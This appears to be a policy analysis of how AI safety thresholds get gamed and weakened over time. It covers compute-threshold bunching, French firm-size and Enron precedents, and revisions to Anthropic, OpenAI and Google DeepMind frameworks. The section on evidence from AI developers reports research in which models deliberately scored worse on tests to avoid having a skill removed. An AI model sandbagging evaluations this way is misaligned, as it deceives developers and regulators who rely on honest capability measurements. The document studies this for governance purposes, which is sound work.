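In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In the paper's basic model, a regulator cares about a goal but can see only a proxy for it, and permits anything that scores above a cut-off on the proxy. In tests for dangerous abilities, an AI system usually passes by scoring below the cut-off instead, but the same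 reasoning applies.

Regressional effects come from noise, because selecting for an extreme score also selects for luck. Suppose a company trains ten equally dangerous versions of a model, each with a true score of 50 on a danger test whose random error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The company may release any version that scores below 45. Each version has a 16% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 82%. The company could release a passing version in good faith, although it is just as dangerous as the other nine. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that every inexact measure has this problem.

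Extremal effects occur when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range stops holding outside it. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. A promised share of compute could fail similarly. Raising a 25-person safety team's share from 1% to 5% might let it run experiments it had been putting off, but raising the share to 50% might leave most of the team's chips idle.

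In a causal effect, somebody changes the proxy without changing what it stands for, as when a teacher alters grades. A company might measure how often its model answers dangerous requests, then train the model to refuse the specific requests in the test. The rate would fall, but the model might answer other dangerous requests as often as before.

Adversarial effects involve a second party with aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras. An AI law with lighter duties below 10²⁶ FLOP gives a developer a reason to plan a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and to look for improvements that don't add to the counted compute.

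The four effects often occur together, but they need different remedies. A more accurate test reduces the role of luck, but it does much less to constrain a company that is determined to pass.

### When it pays to stop at the line

Suppose a law imposes duties costing K on any developer whose training run exceeds a cut-off T. A developer earns a profit π(C) from a run of size C, and without the law would choose the size S that makes this profit largest. If S is above T, the developer can pay for the duties and earn π(S) − K, or stop at the line and earn π(T). It stops when

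π(S) − π(T) < K

If a developer would earn $30 million more at its preferred size than by stopping at the threshold, but the duties above the threshold cost $40 million, it will stop there because crossing would leave it $10 million worse off. A developer with $50 million to gain would cross and pay for the duties.

Profit changes little near its peak, so a developer loses almost nothing by training a slightly smaller model and much more by training a far smaller one. Suppose every developer's lost profit grows with the square of the reduction in compute, at the same rate, and the developer with $30 million at stake wanted to use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP against a cut-off of 10²⁶. Every developer that preferred to use between 10²⁶ and about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then stop at the cut-off. A chart of training runs would show bunching there and an empty stretch above it. If the duties cost only $20 million,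 the empty stretch would end at about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold that triggers only a notification should therefore cause very little bunching.

A developer that stays under the threshold by training a smaller and safer model has done what the law intended. But a developer can also cross the threshold and report that it did not, and its reports would look the same as those of a developer that had stopped. If regulators have a 10% chance of finding out and would impose a $100 million penalty, the expected penalty for hiding the run is $10 million. The developer in the example would gain $20 million by hiding the run, gain nothing by stopping, and lose $10 million by crossing honestly.

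### French firms with 49 employees

French firms with at least 50 employees have had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee and share profits with staff, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied the effect in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, using tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007, including about 200,000 manufacturers. Firm sizes normally follow a power law, a smooth curve on which larger firms become rarer at a steady rate. The French curve had a bulge that began at around 46 employees, a sharp drop at 50, and a dip that lasted until about 59, after which it resumed its usual slope at a lower level.

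About 12% of firms with 49 employees had exactly 49 again the next year, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52. Garicano and colleagues estimated from the shape of the curve that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the cost to France at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

But the tax records contain the headcount each employer declares. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated headcount from payroll records, which employers cannot easily falsify, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Honest counting errors would not explain why under-reporting by one employee jumped at 50 real employees, under-reporting by two jumped at 51, and so on, each time the number a firm had to leave out to declare 49.

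The false figures seem to have helped firms avoid setting up works councils. The share of firms with a council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount passed 49, but barely changed when the real headcount reached 50. Trade unions looking for firms without a council could usually see only the declared figure.

Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting but doubted it mattered much. Employers risked large fines and even prison, and France had 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Firms near the threshold also invested more per worker, which suggested they were really avoiding new hires, but understating headcount also raises reported investment per worker. The researchers' cost estimate is more robust than the spike because it depends mainly on the lower curve for larger firms, and they obtained similar results from payroll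 data.

The steps that Askenazy and colleagues found are hard to explain without deliberate misreporting. They also found that under-reporting firms grew about as fast as the others. The French case is therefore better evidence that companies misstate a number nobody checks than that they hold back growth to stay under a threshold.

### Enron and the 3% rule

Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, used partnerships to keep debt off its balance sheet. Accounting rules allowed this if an independent investor controlled the partnership and put up at least 3% of its capital. That money had to remain at risk throughout, to show that the partnership was separate from the company.

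*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), written by a committee of Enron's own board, describes how Enron tried to satisfy the rule in 1997. Enron wanted to buy out a pension fund's share of a joint venture for $383 million but could not find the new outside partner it needed. It used Chewco, a partnership that an Enron employee managed. Chewco's money came from a $240 million bank loan that Enron guaranteed, a $132 million advance from the joint venture, and $11.5 million of "equity", almost exactly 3% of the total.

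Only about $125,000 of the equity came from the Enron employee. Barclays, a British bank, supplied the other $11.4 million through what the parties called "equity loans". Under the documents, Barclays would receive a "yield" instead of interest, so that the bank could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as an investment. Barclays also insisted on $6.6 million in cash as security. That left at most $4.9 million at risk, or 1.3% of the capital. When Enron corrected its accounts four years later, its reported 1997 debt rose by $711 million and its 1997 profit fell from $105 million to $77 million.

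Chewco did not meet the 3% requirement, so this was more a disguised breach than a case of gaming. Powers and colleagues could not establish whether the cause was carelessness or self-interest, because several people involved refused to talk to them.

Enron's later "Raptor" partnerships are a closer match. A fund run by Enron's chief financial officer supplied the outside equity, and the Raptors then promised to cover losses on Enron's investments. But they would have had to pay mostly with Enron's own shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. The Raptors produced more than 80% of Enron's reported pre-tax earnings in the second half of 2000. An auditor could have checked the percentage of outside equity without noticing that Enron still bore the risk.

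### Evidence from AI developers

For AI, it is important to separate evidence that something happens from evidence that a developer does it to escape a threshold.

| Tactic | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Withholding the figures needed to estimate training compute | Shown, though possible only as a way of avoiding a threshold |
| Stopping a training run just below a compute threshold | Possible |
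| Gaining ability in ways that a compute threshold misses | Shown, though possible only as deliberate avoidance |
| Presenting a favourable version or figure | Shown |
| Testing a model with too little effort | Shown to lower scores, possible as a deliberate tactic |
| A model scoring badly on purpose | Shown in experiments, suspected in company safety tests |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the drop may be due to new questions and newly included companies. Training compute was among the subjects developers disclosed least about. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for this secrecy, but it also hides evidence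 of any bunching.

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. When a developer has not reported the details, Epoch AI may have to infer the compute from benchmark scores. These estimates are probably too rough to reveal bunching. In an illustration by Garicano and colleagues, typical errors of about 65% made the French spike almost impossible to see. If a developer stayed below the threshold by using better methods, its benchmark scores would also make it look as though it had used more compute and crossed the threshold.

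Researchers will soon have more models to study. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. The larger sample would help only if developers also disclosed better figures.

Regulators can demand unpublished figures but have trouble checking them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the regimes it reviews has an independent technical way to confirm reported compute or detect undisclosed training runs. A developer could therefore under-report its compute, much as French firms under-reported their staff.

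Developers can also make a model more capable without adding much to its counted compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four methods that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using extra compute when the model answers. It suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons for longer. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a related method called reincarnation, in which developers use a previously trained system to speed up the reinforcement learning of a new one. All these methods can save money, so a developer may use them without thinking about the law.

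A company can choose to test a favourable version of its model, and the clearest example comes from a public ranking. In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 to LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. That version was tuned for conversation and was not the one Meta released. Meta wanted a high score, whereas a company close to a danger threshold would want a low one, but either could benefit from this choice. Companies can also choose how to describe a result, as when Anthropic reported an acceleration of "less than" 2 while one of its indicators implied 1.97.

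A model's score also depends on how hard testers try to get the best out of it, which researchers call elicitation. In the simulated network attack described earlier, a company that allowed the model fewer tokens would get a lower score, even if it only wanted to save money.

Sometimes a model deliberately lowers its own score, which may mislead its developer as badly as the public. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found in 2024 that several leading models deliberately did worse at arithmetic after learning that a high score would lead developers to remove the skill. It is less certain whether this behaviour has affected a company's decision about a threshold. Anterola and colleagues suspected it in Anthropic's biological trials but could not confirm it.

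### Remedies and their costs

A safety margin, meaning a stricter cut-off than the one the company cares about, allows for luck and weak testing. In the example of the ten equally dangerous versions, lowering the pass mark from 45 to 35 would reduce the chance that any of them passes from 82% to about 1%. But a safer model with a true score of 40 would then pass only 16% of the time instead of 84%. To avoid failing so many safer models, a company could keep the pass mark at 45, test its chosen version again and count only the second result. A dangerous version would then have a 16% chance of passing, however many versions the company had tried. Neither remedy stops a company from training a model to do badly on the test.

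Using several indicators makes a threshold harder to game, particularly if the company doesn't choose all of them. It can also reveal that a model is holding back on tests, because its performance in ordinary use may contradict its scores. But the company then needs a rule for conflicting results. If any one of five independent tests can trigger safeguards, and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless model will trigger them 23% of the time. If all five have to agree, a company that wants to avoid the safeguards needs to game only one. Some distortion will remain either way. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) argues that it is partly unavoidable whenever people use a metric to motivate behaviour.

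Having outsiders do the measuring is the most direct way to counter misreporting, selective testing and weak elicitation. In the earlier example, with a $100 million penalty, hiding a training run would be worse for the developer than stopping only if regulators had more than a 30% chance of discovering it. Askenazy and colleagues recommend that governments enforce the French rules using reliable records that firms already have to file. An auditor could check a developer's reported compute against chip purchases, cloud invoices and electricity bills, because suppliers keep their own copies of these records.

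Audits take auditors' time and could expose trade secrets. Whoever does the measuring also has to be independent. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, approved the later hedging deals and charged $5.7 million for advice on those and the Chewco transactions, on top of its regular audit fees. A company that picks and pays its own evaluator creates a similar conflict of interest.

Anti-avoidance clauses cover arrangements that satisfy a rule's wording but not its purpose. Under a one-third threshold for model modifications, like the EU's, a developer might make two successive modifications of 30% each and stay below the threshold both times. A clause could require the developer to add the two together, or let a regulator disregard the split if its only purpose was to avoid the threshold. The EU can also designate dangerous models below 10²⁵ FLOP, which has a similar effect and doesn't require proof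 of motive.

These clauses make the law less predictable. A developer could no longer tell from arithmetic alone whether a duty applied, and one that reused an old model simply to save money might have to explain why. The clauses also need to be enforced. The 3% rule already required Enron's outside investors to have real money at risk, but Enron and Andersen did not look closely at Chewco until 2001.

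Legislators can reduce honest bunching by making the cost of crossing a line less abrupt. France changed its law in 2019 so that some duties apply only after a firm has exceeded the threshold for five consecutive years. That helps firms that grow only briefly, but five years would cover several generations of AI models, so gradual duties would suit AI better. If a law divided the $40 million of duties into four steps of $10 million, at 1, 2, 3 and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer with $30 million to gain would cross the first line and still come out $20 million ahead. Each step might cause a little bunching, and models just above the first line would get less scrutiny than under a single threshold.

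## How do thresholds change over time?

A company that sets its own threshold has less need to game it, because the company can revise the threshold instead, and sometimes it should. Anthropic points out that language models were "essentially chat interfaces" when it wrote the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. They can now browse the web, run code and act on their own, which creates risks that an unchanged policy could have missed. By July 2026 the RSP had reached its ninth version, 3.4. Some revisions made it stricter, and others removed promises.

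### Five kinds of drift

Drift is change over time in a threshold. A speed limit of 50 km/h could drift in five ways.

| Kind of drift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What the words or measurements mean | Police measure average speed over a journey instead of speed at one point |
| Level | The cut-off | The limit rises to 60 |
| Scope | Who or what the threshold covers | Taxis become exempt |
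| Consequence | What happens at the threshold | Drivers get a warning letter instead of a fine |
| Binding force | How firm the commitment is | The limit becomes a recommendation |

Drift in level is the easiest kind to notice because the number changes. OpenAI's profit caps, for example, rose by 20% a year until the company removed them. The other kinds can leave the number unchanged, so outsiders have to compare the old and new texts to find them. Principles can drift too, as when Google dropped its list of AI applications it would not pursue.

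### The RSP's first two years

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Unlike those pathogens, the systems covered by the higher ASLs did not exist yet. Anthropic compared writing rules for them to "building the airplane while flying it", and left the later levels for future versions of the policy. When it announced the policy, it promised to write the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3, which meant deciding what ASL-4 required while that level was still too far away to affect a launch.

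Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy before releasing version 2.0 in October 2024. It disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It also extended the testing interval to six months, explaining that the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality testing.

Anthropic had also not designed its tests in one area to establish the safety buffer that Version 1.0 called for. Tests were supposed to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase, so a model that narrowly avoided triggering the warning in one round would still be a factor of 1.5 short of the dangerous level in the next. Version 2.0 replaced the sixfold buffer with "informal estimates" of how further progress would affect the results.

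In both cases Anthropic relaxed a requirement it had just failed to meet. Its reasons are credible, since it couldn't measure the buffer reliably, and outsiders probably wouldn't have known about the late tests if it hadn't disclosed them. But a three-day delay doesn't by itself justify adding three months to the testing interval, so the case for the change depends on whether the tests improved.

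In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to define each level before reaching the one below it. Anthropic explained that its capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Fifty-two days later, it activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 without having written the ASL-4 safeguards. By then, Anthropic had to describe a threshold's safeguards only before training or deploying a model that reached it. That reasoning explains why Anthropic dropped fixed levels, but not why it moved the deadline for describing safeguards later. It could have promised to describe the safeguards for the next threshold in each area, such as biological weapons, before reaching the current one.

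Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4. It amended a footnote on which attackers the ASL-3 security standard had to protect a model's weights from. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees under a government's influence. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

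Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons such as biological ones came from many people using a model without safeguards. It thought a widely shared way around the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. But a single employee who stole and published the weights would also give many people a model without safeguards. In its explanation, Anthropic did not say whether it could have met the earlier standard by launch day.

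### Removing the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting the British government's interest in such policies, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP. Under that commitment, Anthropic would stop scaling up its models or delay releasing them if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 2.2 described the RSP as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that wording.

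The commitment had been weaker than many people thought. According to GovAI, the first version already had an escape clause, but it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor bringing the world close to catastrophe. From October 2024, version 2.0 let Anthropic lower its own safeguards if even one other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

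GovAI explains that version 3.0 also reversed the default. Previously, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not keep up. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and has to strengthen them only if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections as an unconditional commitment.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ greatly for automated AI research, where Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met its threshold. Anthropic recommends that any developer meeting this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that using or stealing its models would not make even a team backed by a leading state much more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends internal controls that restrain everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic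 itself plans to complete ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of its AI development, test its models and safeguards, and publish the results. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Version 3.0 also changed which risks the policy covers. Anthropic added sabotage by AI systems but removed nuclear and radiological weapons. It also removed cyber operations, which it had previously listed as a capability that might need stronger safeguards. GovAI found no explanation in the policy for these removals, which came two months before Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack.

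### What Anthropic promised instead

Anthropic replaced the pause partly with commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two commitments in the table apply to models that reach the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic has to do |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead |
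| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying as needed |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. The promise to match careful competitors is also hard to trigger, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about all of them. If it had four competitors and an independent 80% chance of confirming that each was careful enough, its chance of confirming all four would be about 41%.

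The Risk Reports are the second replacement. Under the old policy, a finding of unacceptable risk implied a halt, but Anthropic can now proceed if it explains why the benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic considers industry-wide risk high and relies on the argument that its own models add little to that risk, it must also compare its safeguards with competitors' and describe its efforts to alert the public and encourage regulation.

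GovAI values these reports partly because they cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But it doubts that admitting unacceptable risk in a report would cause the same reaction as breaking a promise to pause.

### How the roadmap goals turned out

The third replacement is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic describes the goals as "not hard commitments" and promises to grade its own progress openly. By October 2026 it had moved five of its original goals to an archive.

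| Goal set in February 2026 | Original target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention and misuse | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Publish proposals for managing AI risk across the industry | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
| Check training data and models against Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Reworded in July, retired on 19 October |
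| Find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

The last of these has the clearest numeric result. Anthropic built an automated system and tried it on eight questions from its programme for outside testers, against three generations of safeguards. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself, but it published enough detail for outsiders to question it. They could object, for example, that beating the best submission in each case doesn't show that the system found as wide a variety of weaknesses as all the testers together.

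The archive also records changes to the goals. One of the security projects was a study of how Anthropic could work under extreme security, including on isolated networks. Ten days before the first phase was due in May, the company moved the deadline to 30 September so that staff could work on other security improvements. It later reported that it had "broadly achieved" the goal, though without focusing on the physical security controls in the original description.

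Anthropic redefined another deadline. It had promised to update Claude's public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes. In July it specified that the 90 days would start when it deployed a model trained on the new text, and called this a clarification. If the company changed the text on 1 January and deployed the model on 1 May, the deadline would move from 1 April to 30 July.

Anthropic retired the whole constitution goal 18 days after the target date and acknowledged that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended. It had also stopped routinely checking its training data against the constitution because the checks found nothing that its other reviews had missed. Anthropic has said it will try not to weaken goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them", and outsiders can check this against the archived wording.

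At least one of the newer goals is very easy to meet. Anthropic (2026) promises that by 15 January 2027 it will either publish a policy proposal on the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to.

### Was Anthropic right to drop the pause?

Anthropic argues that pausing alone would make its own work safer but could leave the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

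Suppose Anthropic's models add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a less careful rival's models add three. Pausing would remove Anthropic's one point, so it would make the world less safe only if losing Anthropic's research and influence raised the rival's risk by more than a third. With three such rivals, totaling nine points, an increase of just over 11% would be enough.

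The argument is therefore stronger when there are more careless rivals and when Anthropic has more influence over them, though that influence is hard to measure. It is weaker for short pauses, since Anthropic would lose little influence in a few weeks. The company seems to accept this, as it delayed pretraining in November 2026 without waiting for its competitors.

Anthropic also had practical reasons for the change. It reported that its models had approached thresholds without clearly crossing them. The models passed most of its quick biology tests, but laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. These ambiguous results made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.

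According to GovAI, the threat of a pause also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold. The company's November determination fits this explanation, since declaring the threshold met no longer implied a pause.

GovAI's researchers first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better to drop the promise openly than to keep it and use the escape clause, which would have encouraged the company to understate how much risk it was adding. But they criticised Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was binding and for not adding more commitments within its own control. They suggested minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap's safety goals, a numeric threshold that Anthropic could meet whatever its rivals did.

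Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and sees "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety, but Anthropic itself decides whether the argument is good. Mowshowitz accepts that a company can't know all its red lines in advance, but thinks it should be able to name some of them.

The disagreement depends partly on whether public goals can motivate a company as well as a possible pause did. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that such policies were originally meant, in part, to make developers work urgently on safeguards. Anthropic says the old policy did this for its ASL-3 protections. The roadmap has led to useful work, but the company has put other priorities ahead of the roadmap's goals at least once.

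Little in the new policy would stop a release, as Mowshowitz argues, but outsiders now learn more about the risks, as GovAI notes. That information makes people safer only if somebody acts on it. Mowshowitz later wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

GovAI worried that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made theirs depend on what competitors did.

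OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework says that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions make the clause narrower than a general permission to match competitors, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

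The same revision dropped persuasion, one of the four risk categories in the original 2023 framework. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through other rules, including limits on using its products for political campaigning. It had rated GPT-4o and o1 medium risk for persuasion, one level below High. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could not release a model still rated High after safeguards. The category had not blocked a release when OpenAI removed it, though it might soon have done so.

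Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction on this risk in September 2025, when it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Its framework had already become looser in other ways. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress, but the February 2025 version set no fixed interval. In that version, Google DeepMind also said that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

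If every company can relax its safeguards when a rival does, one careless developer can weaken the commitments of all the others. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival limits how far its standards could fall, but they could still fall a long way if the rival's were very low.

### Telling learning from weakening

To judge whether a revised threshold reflects learning or a weaker commitment, it helps to know when the company changed it, whether the new threshold is looser or stricter, and who approved the change.

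| Change | Timing | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's longer testing interval and the end of its sixfold buffer, October 2024 | After falling short of both requirements | Looser |
| OpenAI's removal of persuasion, April 2025 | While its models were one level below High | Looser |
| Anthropic's exclusion of more insiders, May 2025 | Eight days before the standard first applied to a released model | Looser |
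| Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold, September 2025 | Not close to any announced crossing | Stricter |
| Anthropic's replacement of its entry-level researcher threshold, February 2026 | Two weeks after saying it was hard to rule out | Looser |
| Anthropic's removal of the pause, February 2026 | Before it had announced any pause under the policy | Looser |
| New power for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews, April 2026 | Not close to any announced crossing | Stricter |

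A change loosens a commitment if the old wording covered cases that the new wording misses, and tightens it if the new wording adds cases. On 13 May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covered employees who steal model weights, but under the next day's wording such an employee could fall outside it. Some changes loosen a commitment in one respect and tighten it in another. When Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, it gave up fixed pass marks but required staff to make a positive case for safety.

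The timing of a revision is limited evidence of bad faith, because a company learns most about a threshold when it is about to apply it, so honest corrections will also cluster near crossings. But honest corrections should sometimes make a threshold stricter. If a company's revisions near crossings nearly always loosen the rules, the pattern is unlikely to be explained by what the company learned.

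By these criteria, the exclusion of insiders looks most like weakening. It came just before a launch and made the standard easier to meet, and the reason for it does not cover the theft and publication of a model. Replacing the entry-level researcher threshold is a less clear case. Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models, and the new policy dropped that requirement. But Anthropic kept part of the requirement's substance, because it had already promised sabotage risk reports for future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

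The approval process does little to resolve such doubts. Under the current policy, Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. No outsider has to agree. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect, so it could loosen a threshold and release a model under the new wording the same day.

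A waiting period would make this harder. Anthropic could apply stricter wording immediately but looser wording only to models whose training starts after it publishes the change. Under that rule, Opus 4 would have had to meet the earlier security standard, and the exclusion of insiders would have begun with a later model.

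## Who can enforce a company's own threshold?

A waiting period before looser wording takes effect would help only if somebody could hold the company to it. The table lists the possible enforcers roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Enforcer | What they can compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers | Nothing, though they can publish criticism | The company controls their access |
| Staff | An internal investigation | The company decides what the investigation found |
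| Shareholders | Compensation, if they win in court | They have to show a financial or legal wrong to investors |
| Executives | A delay, or stronger safeguards | They are also responsible for revenue |
| Board and trustees | A change of policy or of executives | They depend on executives for information |
| Contract partners | Whatever the contract promises them | They negotiate for their own interests |
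| Regulators | Documents and testimony, and sometimes changes to a model | They can enforce only the duties in their statutes |
| Courts | Damages, or an order to stop | Somebody with a legal right to sue has to bring a case |

### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), anonymously or by name, to the responsible scaling officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, one of the recipients must be a board member. Anthropic must investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and record what it found. The board receives a summary every quarter and is told immediately about a confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. Anthropic does not commit to telling the public, saying only that it "may provide public notice".

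The responsible scaling officer also interprets the policy. An employee who believes that Anthropic has missed a deadline can point to the date, but if the employee believes that a model has reached a capability threshold, the officer may say that the threshold means something else. Anthropic also commissions a third party to check each year whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. The policy allows six months between risk reports, so the reviewer could object to a gap of seven months, but would not have to consider whether a report was right about the risk.

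In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of tests three days late. It also disclosed that, when testing whether a model could act autonomously, it had replaced the placeholder tasks named in its policy with others it considered better. Anyone could prove the first breach by checking the dates, but the second was open to interpretation because the policy was ambiguous about whether Anthropic had to amend the text first. Yet the three-day delay probably made little difference to safety, whereas a change of test can decide whether a model passes.

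The Long-Term Benefit Trust could put more pressure on executives than a reviewer can, because it appoints some of the directors. It also has to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in the company. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's stock market filing that the founders will largely control Anthropic through a special class of share. He also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust would gain control once enough founders had left. Until then, it is better able to check one or two executives than a united group of founders.

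### Shareholders and business partners

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's debut valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% would have been $30 billion, so the $2 million alternative lets many more investors sue. But the law protects directors who made an informed, disinterested decision that a reasonable person could have approved. A missed numeric threshold would be useful evidence that directors had ignored a warning, though it would not win the case by itself.

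Contract partners have had more influence. Microsoft could block OpenAI's restructuring until it agreed to the terms, and other investors could have reclaimed billions of dollars if OpenAI had missed its deadlines. These rights protected the partners' own money. A large customer or cloud supplier could use the same kind of contract to suspend work if a developer missed a safety threshold. A numeric threshold would help both sides avoid a costly legal dispute over the meaning of a word like "adequate".

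### How California makes a policy binding

Since January 2026, California has made part of these voluntary policies enforceable. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities and how it applies safeguards once it has assessed them. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

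SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, and bans large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. Good faith is a defence if the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, but the statute provides no such defence for breaking the framework itself. If a developer promised in its framework to stop a job within 35 seconds and took 50, its good intentions would not excuse the breach, although they might reduce the penalty.

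That penalty is small. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. Even for a developer just above the law's $500 million revenue cutoff, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Suppose a company could earn $40 million by releasing a model a month before its safeguards were ready. Even if the attorney general were certain to find out, the penalty would exceed the gain only if a court counted more than 40 violations. SB 53 does not specify whether keeping the model on sale for 30 days is one violation or 30. A public finding that a company had broken the law might worry its executives more than the fine.

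Staff can help the attorney general discover a breach. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law, which includes breaking its own framework. An employer that punishes someone for reporting must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

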